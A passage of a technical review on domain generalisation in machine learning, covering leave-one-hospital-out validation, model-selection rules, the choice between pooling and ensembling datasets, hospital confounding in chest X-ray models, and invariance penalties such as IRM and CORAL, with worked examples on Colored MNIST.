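*Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models* (2026) tests predictions separately on new stays in known hospitals and on 626 stays in 20 hospitals excluded from the fitting. One of its models is a regression with a separate adjustment for each hospital. The predictions include that adjustment only for the known hospitals, because there are no data to estimate it for the excluded ones.

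*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, includes a real case with five hospitals. In its Camelyon17 dataset, a model has to detect tumours in small images cut from slides of lymph-node tissue. Pooled ERM trained on three of the hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of other images from those three, 84.9% from the fourth and 70.3% from the fifth. Testing only on the three training hospitals would not have revealed the much lower accuracy at the fifth. Some of the first drop may not be due to the change of hospital, because the 93.2% was measured on images from the same slides as the training images. The researchers also chose the fifth hospital for the final test because its images looked the most distinctive.

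A random split can also favour the wrong model. Andrews and colleagues predicted the sure payment that people would accept in place of a gamble. Within a subject group, flexible machine learning methods slightly outperformed standard economic models in most cases. Across groups, the flexible methods did much worse than the economic models in the worst cases. The researchers divided each model's error in a new group by the lowest error any of the models achieved when fitted to that group. The 5th percentile of this ratio was 1.02 for both a random forest and cumulative prospect theory, an economic model, but the 95th percentile was 6.42 for the random forest and 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory.

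### The procedure

Baygin and colleagues call the full design nested group cross-validation. For five hospitals it can run as follows:

1. Set aside every record from one hospital.
2. For each candidate setting, train on three of the other four hospitals and score the model on the fourth. Rotate through the four and average the scores.
3. Retrain on all four with the best setting, and score the result once on the hospital set aside.
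4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for each hospital, and report all five scores, their average and the worst.
5. For the model that will go into use, repeat the selection in step 2 with all five hospitals and train on all of them.

With 20 candidate settings, the first four steps take 5 × (4 × 20 + 1) = 405 fits. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) used this design in a robustness check on four groups of sepsis patients, choosing among 11 strengths of regularisation without using the held-out group. Every step that learns from the data belongs inside the loop, including selecting covariates and computing the means used to normalise them. The scores therefore describe the whole procedure rather than one particular model.

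The average score across hospitals should usually weight them equally, or the largest will dominate it. An average can also hide a poor result at one hospital, so the spread between hospitals matters too. *DGSAM* (2025) reports the standard deviation across test domains alongside the average used in DomainBed. The figure after a ± sign, by contrast, usually measures variation between repeated runs on the same domains, and it can be tiny even when results differ greatly between domains.

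The worst score depends heavily on which domains are in the collection. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) shows this with coloured digits. When colour suggested the wrong label in only one domain, models did far worse in that domain than in the median domain. The gap became much smaller after the researchers added a second domain with misleading colours.

A low score can occur without a shift, because some hospitals are harder to predict for. Koh and colleagues therefore recommend, where possible, training a second model on data that also includes the test domain, and comparing the two models' scores on the same test data. In records of New York police stops, they found large differences in performance between locations and between racial groups. Training on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the differences, so a shift could not be the cause.

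### What five scores can establish

Suppose the five held-out error rates are 10%, 12%, 15%, 18% and 20%. Their mean is 15% and their standard deviation is 4.1 percentage points. If the hospitals are random draws and error rates are roughly normal across hospitals, the 95% interval for the sixth hospital's error is

$$15\;\pm\;2.78\times 4.1\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac15}\;\approx\;15\pm 12.5$$

or 2.5% to 27.5%. The 95% interval for the average hospital is narrower, from about 10% to 20%. Both are approximate, since the five models share most of their training data and the scores are not independent.

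Testing more patients at each hospital would barely narrow the interval for the sixth hospital, because with 1,000 per hospital, chance in which patients were tested accounts for less than a tenth of the variance between the scores. Raising the number to a million would narrow the interval from ±12.5 to about ±12.1. Resampling patients also fails to capture how a new hospital might differ. The intervals in *REVELIO*, for example, come from resampling participants, so they cover uncertainty about the people in a held-out domain but not about how the next domain will differ.

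Andrews and colleagues derived an interval that doesn't need the normal distribution. From n observed domains, train on every possible set of r and test on every domain left over. Let q be the τ-quantile of all these errors. If the domains are random draws, a model trained on r of them at random has an error in a new domain that satisfies

$$P(\text{error}\le q)\;\ge\;\tau\,\frac{n-r}{n+1}$$

With five hospitals, four of them used for training, and τ = 1, q is the worst error in the leave-one-domain-out test. The error at a sixth hospital is then guaranteed to be no higher than q with a probability of only 1/6, though the true probability may well be higher. For a model fixed before anyone looked at the five hospitals, the same formula gives 5/6. A 90% guarantee for models trained on four hospitals would require 49 hospitals.

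If the target comes from a different population of hospitals, the guarantee weakens further. Suppose each kind of hospital is between 1/Γ and Γ times as common among possible targets as among possible sources. The n + 1 in the formula then becomes n + Γ², and q is computed from errors weighted to match the targets. For models trained on a single hospital, with five hospitals and τ = 1, a Γ of 2 lowers the guarantee from 67% to 44%.

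### Three rules for choosing settings

Every method has settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing these settings is part of the learning problem, and that a DG method without a rule for choosing them is incomplete. They compared three such rules.

Under training-domain validation, the developer holds out part of each source domain (20% in DomainBed), pools the held-out data and picks the model with the highest accuracy on it. This makes sense if the target resembles the sources. Leave-one-domain-out selection is step 2 of the procedure above, followed by retraining on all the sources. It suits a target drawn at random from the same population of domains as the sources. Oracle selection picks the model with the highest accuracy on labelled target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to compare methods,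 but it indicates how much a better selection rule might improve accuracy. They limited it to 20 settings per method and did not use it to decide when to stop training.

The choice of rule matters most on Colored MNIST, where the task is to sort coloured digits into two classes. The digits are like those in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and shape alone again gives at most 75% accuracy. In the three domains, a digit's colour matches its label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. The table shows average accuracy over the three held-out domains, as reported in the first version of the paper, for pooled ERM and invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every source domain.

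| Selection rule | Pooled ERM | IRM | IRM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0 | 51.8 | −0.2 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 | 36.3 | +2.1 |
| Oracle | 58.5 | 70.2 | +11.7 |

Depending on the rule, IRM is either no better than pooled ERM or almost 12 points better.

Simple arithmetic roughly accounts for the first two rows. When the 10% domain is the target, colour predicts the label correctly about 85% of the time in the sources. Validation on source data therefore favours a model that follows colour, which scores 10% on the target. When either of the other domains is the target, the colour cues in the two sources nearly cancel out, so the model relies on shape and can reach 75%. The average across the three targets is then about 53%.

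Leave-one-domain-out selection does worse because only two source domains remain, so it trains on one and tests on the other. If the sources are the 80% and 10% domains, a model that has learned colour well in one scores 10% or 20% in the other, below the 50% scored by a model that has learned nothing. The rule therefore probably favours settings that barely fit the data. Scores of 50, 50 and 10 would average 37. IRM gets close to the 75% limit under oracle selection, so good settings exist, but neither legitimate rule selected them.

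Colored MNIST is an extreme case. For pooled ERM, training-domain validation beat leave-one-domain-out selection by an average of 3.2 points over all seven datasets, but by only 0.8 points over the six datasets other than Colored MNIST.

Other researchers prefer to validate on whole held-out domains. In *Finding lost DG*, an earlier version of the paper on the limits of general-purpose methods, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) point out that accuracy on familiar domains tends to overestimate accuracy on new ones. They used linear models, whose complexity is easy to control, and found that selecting models on held-out domains gave better results. It also favoured simpler models, as their theory predicts, because a model can overfit to the training domains as well as to individual records.

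Koh and colleagues set aside validation domains separate from both the training and test domains. Their wildlife dataset has 243 cameras for training, 32 for validation and 48 for testing. Choosing settings on the validation domains gave equal or better results than choosing them on held-out data from the training domains. The largest gain was on Camelyon17, from 65.8% to 70.3%, but repeated runs there had standard deviations of 5 to 6 points, so the gain is uncertain. Koh and colleagues suggest that DomainBed's opposite result may reflect its few, very different domains. With only five hospitals, permanently reserving one for validation would also remove a fifth of the sources from training, whereas rotating the validation hospital lets all five be used.

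Training-domain validation remains common. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensors, reports that most studies in its field use it. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also uses it on DomainBed. Vedantam and colleagues found that source accuracy ranks models fairly well, which gives the method some support. But on data like Colored MNIST, where a cue reverses in the target, it will choose the wrong model. A later section covers the further problems of choosing settings for a model that has adapted to unlabelled target data.

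### How the test can mislead

Target labels can influence the settings even when nobody deliberately runs oracle selection. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a researcher may narrow the range of settings after seeing target results, then apply a legitimate rule within that range. The paper measures how much target labels could add by comparing oracle selection with validation on source data. On four groups of three test domains, the oracle's advantage ranged from 0.07 to 1.26 points, which is enough to reorder methods that differ by a point or less. The advantage fell by 35% to 79% when the same settings had to be used for all three test domains. A lead that shrinks this way is a sign of tuning on the target. A developer with five hospitals can check for it by holding out two at a time, which gives ten pairs but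 leaves only three hospitals for training.

The same people may also appear in two datasets, for example after a transfer between hospitals, so the training data can include patients from the held-out hospital. Matching identifiers or near-identical records will reveal the overlap, and the score will drop when the developer removes those patients from the training data. The usual version of Rotated MNIST, an image dataset in which each domain shows digits at a different angle, has this fault by design because every domain contains the same 1,000 digits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered this a leak and gave each domain its own digits. Pretrained models can cause a similar leak if their pretraining data included images like those in the test.

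The held-out hospitals may also resemble one another more than the real target resembles any of them. On Camelyon17, a developer who had tested only on the fourth hospital would have expected about 85% accuracy in the fifth, where the actual figure was 70%. In MSDA, if a classifier can pick out the target's unlabelled records much more easily than those of any source hospital, that is a warning sign, though not a reliable one. In DG, the developer has to judge from what is known about the hospitals, such as whether all five are teaching hospitals. Ideally, the developer would hold out the hospital most like the expected target.

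Finally, a benchmark becomes less reliable as more methods are tested on it. Suppose twenty equally good methods are tested on Camelyon17's single test hospital, each scored by its average over ten runs. Individual runs of pooled ERM have a standard deviation of 6.4 points on this hospital. If the other methods vary as much, the best of the twenty averages will be nearly 4 points above the true level by luck alone. Koh and colleagues warn against overfitting to this hospital and ask developers to use it only for final evaluations. Inconsistent testing adds to the problem. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to differences in evaluation protocol, and fixes the data splits, settings and selection rule for the nine methods it compares. Common rules make a comparison fair, but exposing a lead that came from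 luck or repeated tuning requires a test domain that nobody has used before.

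## Pooling the datasets as the baseline

Every method in the later sections has to beat pooled ERM, but "pooled ERM" can mean several different models. The developer has to decide how much weight to give each dataset, whether to fit one model or average several, and which datasets to include. A new method can look good because the developer made these choices badly for the baseline, or because the baseline network was poorly trained. ERM++, a strengthened baseline covered later, addresses the poor training.

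### Weighting people or populations

Suppose three studies with 9,000, 500 and 500 people measure the same quantity, and the developer wants to predict its mean in a fourth population. People vary around their population's mean with variance 1, and the population means vary around an overall mean with variance τ². With nothing else known about the fourth population, the best prediction is the overall mean, which the developer estimates by a weighted average of the three study means. If study k has n_k people and weight w_k, and the weights sum to 1, the error variance of this estimate is

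$$\tau^2\sum_k w_k^2+\sum_k\frac{w_k^2}{n_k}$$

The first term comes from which populations were chosen, and the second from which people were chosen within them. Weighting rows equally gives the three studies weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, while weighting studies equally gives each a weight of one third.

| Weights | Error variance | If τ² = 0 | If τ² = 0.00074 | If τ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
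| Equal for rows | 0.815τ² + 0.0001 | 0.00010 | 0.00070 | 0.00825 |
| Equal for studies | 0.333τ² + 0.00046 | 0.00046 | 0.00070 | 0.00379 |
| Best possible | depends on τ² | 0.00010 | 0.00053 | 0.00377 |

Equal study weights do better than row weights once τ² exceeds about 0.0007. For height, with a standard deviation of 7 cm between people, this would correspond to a standard deviation of only 0.2 cm between population means. Row weighting uses all 10,000 people efficiently, but its first term is as large as if there were only 1.2 populations. With equal study weights, the first term gets the full benefit of three populations, but the second is as large as if there were only 2,200 people.

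The best weights are proportional to 1/(τ² + 1/n_k), a special case of a result in *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Machine Learning* (Guan, Parmigiani and Patil, 2019). These weights move from row weights towards equal weights as τ² grows. But three studies are too few to estimate τ² precisely. Even if the three means were known exactly and came from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for τ² would run from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate. Equal study weights are the safer choice here because the loss from using them is 0.00036 if the populations are identical, whereas the loss from using row weights is about 0.0045 if τ² is 0.01.

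This reasoning assumes that the fourth population is a random draw like the other three. If it is known to resemble the large study, that study deserves more weight. In MSDA, the target's unlabelled records can guide the weights (see the later section). Equal weighting also makes each person in a small study count 18 times as much as a person in the large one, so a few mislabelled records in a small study can make the model's predictions much worse.

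### One model or one per dataset

Instead of pooling the datasets, a developer can fit a separate model to each and average the predictions. Statisticians call pooling "merging" and the alternative "ensembling". Patil and Parmigiani proposed multi-study ensembles in 2018. According to *Multi-Study Boosting* (Shyr, Sur and colleagues, 2022), they found that merging predicted better when the studies were fairly alike, and ensembling did better as the studies became more different. The ensemble's weights can be equal, or the developer can learn them by stacking, which Parmigiani (2022) presents as a way to train a "generalist" for an unseen study. In stacking, each study's model makes predictions for the people in all the studies, and a second regression finds the combination of predictions that best fits their labels.

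Guan and colleagues worked out where the advantage changes hands for linear regression. Let X_k be the table of covariates in study k, R_k = X_kᵀX_k, and R the sum of the R_k. Let R_0 be the same matrix for the test data, and let σ² be the variance of individual outcomes around the regression line. Each study's coefficients deviate from the overall ones, and in the simplest case every coefficient does so independently with the same variance τ². An ensemble with fixed weights w_k then predicts at least as well as the merged model exactly when τ² is at least

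$$\tau_*^2=\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_k w_k^2\,\mathrm{tr}(R_k^{-1}R_0)-\mathrm{tr}(R^{-1}R_0)}{\mathrm{tr}\big(R^{-1}\sum_k R_k^2\,R^{-1}R_0\big)-\sum_k w_k^2\,\mathrm{tr}(R_0)}$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The numerator is the ensemble's extra sampling noise, which comes from fitting each model to fewer people. The denominator is the merged model's extra sensitivity to differences between studies. It must be positive for a transition point to exist, and with equal weights it is, unless all the R_k are identical. With no covariates except a constant, R_k is simply n_k, and the formula gives the 0.00074 of the worked example.

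In that example, an equally weighted ensemble is the same as a single model with equal study weights, so some of the apparent advantage of ensembling may come from the weighting rather than from fitting separate models. Comparing the two approaches on studies of equal size isolates the effect of separate fitting. For many studies of n people each, with one normally distributed covariate of variance v and no constant, Guan and colleagues show that the transition point approaches σ²/((n − 2)v). For n = 40 and σ² = v = 1, this is 0.026. However, the same formulas imply that with these values neither approach's error variance can exceed the other's by more than about 5%, however large τ² is. With ten independent covariates, the merged model's error variance can be up to 27.5% higher than the ensemble's. The choice between them therefore matters most for small studies with many covariates.

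In simulations with four training and four test studies of 40 people, the observed transition points matched the theory. Lasso regression and small neural networks had transition points at similar levels of heterogeneity, while random forests did not reach one in the range tested. Beyond the transition, the ensembles were only slightly better than pooling, and every method predicted poorly once the studies differed a lot.

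Guan and colleagues also predicted cholesterol from age and gut bacteria. When they split one study into parts, the estimated heterogeneity was far below the transition point, and merging had lower error than ensembling on the held-out part. When they trained on a Chinese and a European study and tested on a third, the estimated heterogeneity was above the transition point, and ensembling did better. Both results match the theory, but the third study had only 32 samples from 13 women, and two training studies are too few to estimate heterogeneity well.

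A later version of the paper, *Merging versus Ensembling in Multi-Study Prediction*, covers curved relationships and penalised regression. For penalised models, the transition point also depends on the true relationship between covariates and outcome, because these models are biased. Shyr and colleagues derived a transition point for boosting, which builds a model by repeatedly fitting to the remaining errors.

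An ensemble can fail badly where the hospitals treat different patients, as in the earlier example of two hospitals with one type of patient each. A merged model would be trained on both types and make no errors there. But ensembling lets hospitals keep their records. *Learning patient-level prediction models across multiple healthcare databases* (Reps, Williams and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a simple form of federated learning, in which sites share models instead of patient data.

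### How an added dataset can do harm

Suppose 20% of patients have a disease in hospital A and 2% in hospital B, and a sign on radiographs is four times as common in the sick as in the healthy. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the sign has a 50% probability of disease in A and 7.5% in B. A model trained on the pooled data can get both right by recognising the hospital from the image. In a third hospital, where 10% have the disease, the correct probability is 31%, but the model may give 7.5% because the scanner resembles B's. If every image there resembles B's, the predicted risks are too low, but the model can still rank patients well. If some images resemble A's and others B's, the ranking gets worse too.

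Zech and colleagues showed how much a network could gain by using the hospital system as a cue. A rule that ignored the radiograph and ranked patients by their hospital system's pneumonia rate reached an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test set from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network trained on pooled data scored 0.931 on the same set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Networks trained on one system alone scored about the same on their own system's patients, with 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH.

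To isolate the cause, the researchers built five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each system. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the proportion of those cases from each system varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on the two training systems | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
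| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the network scored in the internal test. Its scores in Indiana fell, but this trend is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the intervals overlap. Imbalance does not necessarily make pooling a mistake. The network trained on all the original data, in which pneumonia rates differed enormously, scored 0.815 in Indiana, against 0.756 and 0.725 for the networks trained on one hospital system, though these intervals also overlap.

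Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, examined many more combinations, using four chest X-ray datasets and nine labels. They trained a network on one hospital's data, with and without a second hospital's data added, and tested both versions on both hospitals. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among four groups (the sick and the healthy in each hospital). Adding the second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%. When the size of the training set was held constant, it did so in 51%, so part of the usual benefit of a second dataset came from having more training data.

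In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for the patients whom the hospital alone would classify correctly and fell for the others, which suggests that the models relied on the hospital cue. The cue is also hard to remove, since a network could tell two of the datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy using only the central 8 × 8 pixels. For most diseases, the harm was greater when the disease was rarer in the added hospital. The cut-off may partly explain this, because training on more healthy patients lowers all the predicted risks, so more cases are missed. The tests covered only the two training hospitals, so the 43% does not estimate how often pooling hurts at a third.

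One remedy is to drop healthy patients from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the rates match. This balancing improved on the unbalanced pool in 45 of the 47 cases where adding data had hurt, but only 33 of those 45 then beat training on the single hospital's data. It made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where adding data had helped, probably because it discarded data. Balancing is worth testing as an alternative baseline, but it shouldn't be automatic.

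The same problem arises in a Parkinson's disease dataset in which diagnosis is confounded with recruitment site. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) concludes that the pooled AUROC on this dataset cannot show whether a model has recognised the disease from gait, even though no participant appears in both training and test data.

Pooling images without their labels keeps the network from learning which hospital has more disease. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) pretrains a network on unlabelled radiographs from two sites, then fits a simple pneumonia classifier to labels from one of them. The multi-site pretraining raised AUROC at a held-out site by about 0.095. Also training the network to remove site information from its features did not reliably help.

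### More images or more varied images

A pooled dataset usually contains more records than any of its parts, so a model trained on it may score better because it has more data or because the data are more varied. Leave-one-domain-out tests have a similar problem, because holding out a larger dataset leaves less data for training. For this reason, *A Multi-Center Dataset and Benchmark for SYNTAX Segmentation of Coronary Angiograms* (2026) does not attribute the differences it finds between held-out centres to domain shift.

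Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (November 2026) separated the two effects in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, using photographs of the back of the eye from three public datasets: ACRIMA (705 images), ORIGA (650) and RIM-ONE DL (485). They trained five standard image networks on two datasets together and tested them on the whole of the third, with three random seeds. They compared the results with the average score of networks trained on each of the two datasets alone. In a control arm, they cut the pool to the size of the smaller single training set, between about 340 and 450 images. Before looking at the results, they decided to count a gain as supported only if it was at least 0.02 AUROC and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

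Neither arm passed. Average AUROC on the unseen dataset was 0.702 for single-source training and 0.695 for the full pool, a difference of −0.007 (95% interval −0.036 to 0.023). The size-matched pool scored 0.712, a gain of 0.010 over single-source training (−0.004 to 0.025). More varied data of the same size therefore improved AUROC slightly at most, and adding more images did not improve it further. The difference between the two pools was within the variation between seeds, and the researchers did not test it.

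| Unseen dataset | Gain from full pool | Gain from size-matched pool |
|---|---|---|
| ACRIMA | +0.009 | +0.043 |
| ORIGA | +0.008 | +0.031 |
| RIM-ONE DL | −0.038 | −0.043 |

The hospital cue may explain the loss on RIM-ONE DL. The training pool for this target combined ACRIMA, where 56% of images show glaucoma, with ORIGA, where 26% do, the largest difference in prevalence among the three pairs. The control arm kept each dataset's prevalence and showed the same loss. Rahman and colleagues did not test this explanation, and three targets are too few to establish it.

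Pooling protected against choosing the wrong dataset. The full pool beat the worse single source by 0.034 (0.019 to 0.049) but fell short of the better one by 0.048 (0.003 to 0.092). Without target labels, a developer can't tell which source is better, so the fair comparison for the pool is the average of the two.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that neither arm gave a reliable gain, and that they can rule out a gain much larger than 0.02. Their intervals reflect variation between training runs, so this conclusion applies only to these three datasets. Treating the three targets as random draws would give a rough interval of −0.07 to 0.06 for the full pool, so it could still help or harm substantially on other datasets.

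Changing the images' colours helped more than pooling did. In single-source training, matching each image's colour statistics to the source's raised AUROC on unseen datasets by 0.053 (0.046 to 0.060), and stronger random colour changes raised it by 0.052 (0.033 to 0.071). Performance on the networks' own datasets was still far higher, at about 0.91. The researchers did not combine these changes with pooling.

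### Choosing which datasets to pool

*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) found that models trained on several institutions' records performed only modestly better than models trained on one institution's complete data, and that the benefit was clearest when local data were limited. This result doesn't show whether pooling would help a hospital outside the pool, because that hospital has no labelled data of its own. A later section covers evidence from intensive care.

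Before pooling, a developer should tabulate the labels by hospital and test how well a model given only the hospital can predict them. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* recommends both checks, along with separate scores within each hospital. If the hospital-only model does nearly as well as the full one, a high pooled score is weak evidence that the full model will work at a new hospital.

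Each dataset should also be learnable by itself. Rahman and colleagues excluded a fourth dataset, G1020, from training because the standard measurement of the optic disc hardly differed between its glaucoma and normal images. Networks trained and tested within G1020 scored 0.523, so a change of dataset alone could not explain the poor result. Either the labels depend on something that the images don't show, or the researchers' processing of the images hid it. Either way, adding G1020 would have given the networks labels that they couldn't link to the images.

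Comparisons between models trained on different pools need the same test records. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which predicts antibiotic resistance, compares training at Stanford alone with training at four sites. At one site, the median test set had 18,869 cultures for the Stanford models but 3,729 for the pooled models, because the pooled models had trained on the rest. The researchers therefore added runs that left the site out of training and tested every strategy on identical cultures. They also compared pooled models with and without the hospital's identity as an input, and released the version without it, which can run at a hospital outside the pool.

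Trying every combination of datasets is rarely worthwhile, because five datasets can form 31 pools and a handful of held-out scores is too few to rank them reliably. It is better to exclude a dataset for a reason that doesn't depend on those scores, such as a different definition of the disease, and to report the pooled model next to the single-source models it is meant to improve on.

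## Training for features that hold across datasets

A pooled model will use any feature that predicts the label in the combined data, including cues such as the look of a hospital's scans. The methods in this section try to keep only features that relate to the label in the same way in every source domain, hoping that the relation also holds in a new domain. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows. If the cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the photographs from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference suggests that the background is unreliable, but pooling the photographs hides this difference.

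Most of these methods divide the model into a representation Φ, which turns covariates into features, and a classifier w, which turns features into a prediction. The neural-network versions minimise

$$\sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\Phi)+\lambda\cdot\text{penalty}$$

where R_e is the average loss in source e. The penalty is zero when the model meets some condition of invariance, and λ sets how much accuracy on the sources the developer will give up for it. With λ = 0 this is pooled ERM with equal weights for the domains.

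### Matching the features across domains

One possible condition is that the features have the same distribution in every source. Muandet and colleagues built their 2013 method, domain-invariant component analysis (DICA), on it. They start from a kernel k(x, z), a number for how similar two inputs are. For each domain i, the mean map μ_i gives the average similarity of any input to the inputs in that domain. With a suitable kernel, two domains have the same mean map only if they have the same distribution, so the variance of the N mean maps around their average,

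$$V=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\mu_i-\bar\mu\rVert^2,$$

is zero only when all the sources match. DICA looks for a low-dimensional projection B of the data that makes V small but keeps what the inputs reveal about the label. It solves

$$\max_B\;\frac{\frac1n\operatorname{tr}\big(B^\top L(L+n\varepsilon I)^{-1}K^2B\big)}{\operatorname{tr}\big(B^\top KQKB+B^\top KB\big)}$$

K is a table of the similarities between all n training inputs, L is the same for their labels, and ε is a smoothing constant. Q holds the weights used to compute V from the similarities between inputs. The numerator measures how well the projection captures the relation to the label. In the denominator, the first term is V after projection and the second limits complexity. The solution is a set of eigenvectors.

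Statisticians call the distance between two mean maps the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is the average similarity within the first domain, plus that within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. A neural network can use this as its penalty, computed on the features and summed over all pairs of sources. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares only the means m_i and covariance matrices C_i of the features:

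$$\text{penalty}_{\text{CORAL}}=\sum_{i<j}\Big(\lVert m_i-m_j\rVert^2+\lVert C_i-C_j\rVert_F^2\Big)$$

The second norm adds up the squared differences between corresponding matrix entries. CORAL needs no kernel, but it can't detect differences between datasets that have the same means and covariances.

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) learns its own measure of difference. A second classifier, c, tries to name the source domain from the features, and the representation tries to make it fail:

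$$\min_{\Phi,w}\;\max_{c}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)-\lambda\sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[\ell\big(c(\Phi(X)),e\big)\big]$$

Developers usually implement this with a gradient-reversal layer between the features and c. The layer passes the features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation, so each training step improves c and makes the features less useful to it.

All of these penalties have the same problem when label frequencies differ. If two domains have identical feature distributions, any classifier that uses the features must predict the disease equally often in both. Call that rate q, and let p₁ and p₂ be the true rates. The error in each domain is at least the gap between q and its true rate, so

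$$\text{error}_1+\text{error}_2\;\ge\;|p_1-p_2|$$

The pneumonia rate is 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. If a model's features were perfectly matched across the two datasets, its error rates on them would add up to at least 33 percentage points. Calling every radiograph healthy gives a total of 35.4 points, so using the images could lower that total by at most 2.4 points.

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which half the source records and 90% of the target records are positive. If the features are matched fully, a classifier that is perfect on the source predicts "positive" for half the target records, so its accuracy there must be between 40% and 60%. Arjovsky and colleagues mistakenly put it at no more than 20%. Ordinary training on the source would have transferred well here. A small λ limits the loss of accuracy by matching the features only partly, but the theory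 then gives no way to choose how much to match them.

### Matching within each class

The obvious fix is to apply the penalty separately for each label, so that the features of pneumonia cases have the same distribution in every hospital, and so do those of healthy patients. C-DANN does this with domain classifiers that take the label into account. Label frequencies can then differ between hospitals. If they are all that differs (pure label shift), the raw covariates already meet the condition.

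Under covariate shift, the distribution of features within each outcome class usually differs between datasets. Suppose severe patients have a 50% risk and mild patients a 10% risk in every hospital, but half of hospital A's patients are severe and only a tenth of hospital B's. Severe patients then make up 83% of those with the outcome in A and 36% in B. Within-class matching would push the model to discard severity, although severity carries the same risk in both hospitals. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, for inputs with finitely many values and noisy labels, almost any change in P(X) leaves no informative representation with the same within-class distribution in every dataset.

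### Requiring one classifier to be best in every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) lets the feature distributions differ. It asks for a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in each source separately:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every source } e$$

For the usual losses, this means that the average label for given features, E[Y | Φ(X)], is the same in every source. Severity meets this condition in hospitals A and B. Under pure label shift, by contrast, the probability of disease for a given radiograph changes with the disease's frequency, so IRM may reject covariates that within-class matching accepts. The right condition depends on the kind of shift, which the developer has to judge from knowledge of the hospitals.

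The constraint contains an optimisation problem for each domain, which makes it hard to train. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation called IRMv1. Φ produces the prediction directly, and the classifier shrinks to a multiplier w fixed at 1:

$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\left[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right]$$

The derivative is zero in a domain if scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would not reduce the loss there. If the model is overconfident in one hospital and underconfident in another, the penalty is positive.

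Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, use a simpler penalty in their method V-REx, the variance of the losses across the sources:

$$\min_f\;\sum_e R_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\ldots,R_N(f)\big)$$

Training for equal losses across source domains is meant to discourage a model from relying on features whose usefulness varies between them, since relying on such a feature would make the model's loss vary too. Equalising the losses sometimes requires a higher loss in the easiest domain.

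### Colored MNIST in numbers

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, the coloured digits from the earlier comparison of selection rules, to test IRM. The two classes are the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and each digit is red or green. Because 25% of the labels are flipped, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain. In their experiment, colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but 10% of the time in the test domain.

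When shape and colour point to different labels, colour is right 57% of the time in the first training domain and 75% in the second. The most accurate model therefore follows colour in both, and nothing in pooled ERM discourages this. But the penalties respond to the difference in these probabilities between domains. The table compares two simple rules, one that gives colour's label a probability of 85%, its average accuracy in the two training domains, and one that gives shape's label a probability of 75%. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label.

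| | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the two training domains | 80%, 90% | 75%, 75% |
| Accuracy in the test domain | 10% | 75% |
| Losses in the two training domains | 0.509, 0.336 | 0.562, 0.562 |
| Sum of losses | 0.845 | 1.125 |
| IRMv1 penalty before multiplying by λ | 0.0150 | 0 |
| Variance of the losses | 0.0075 | 0 |

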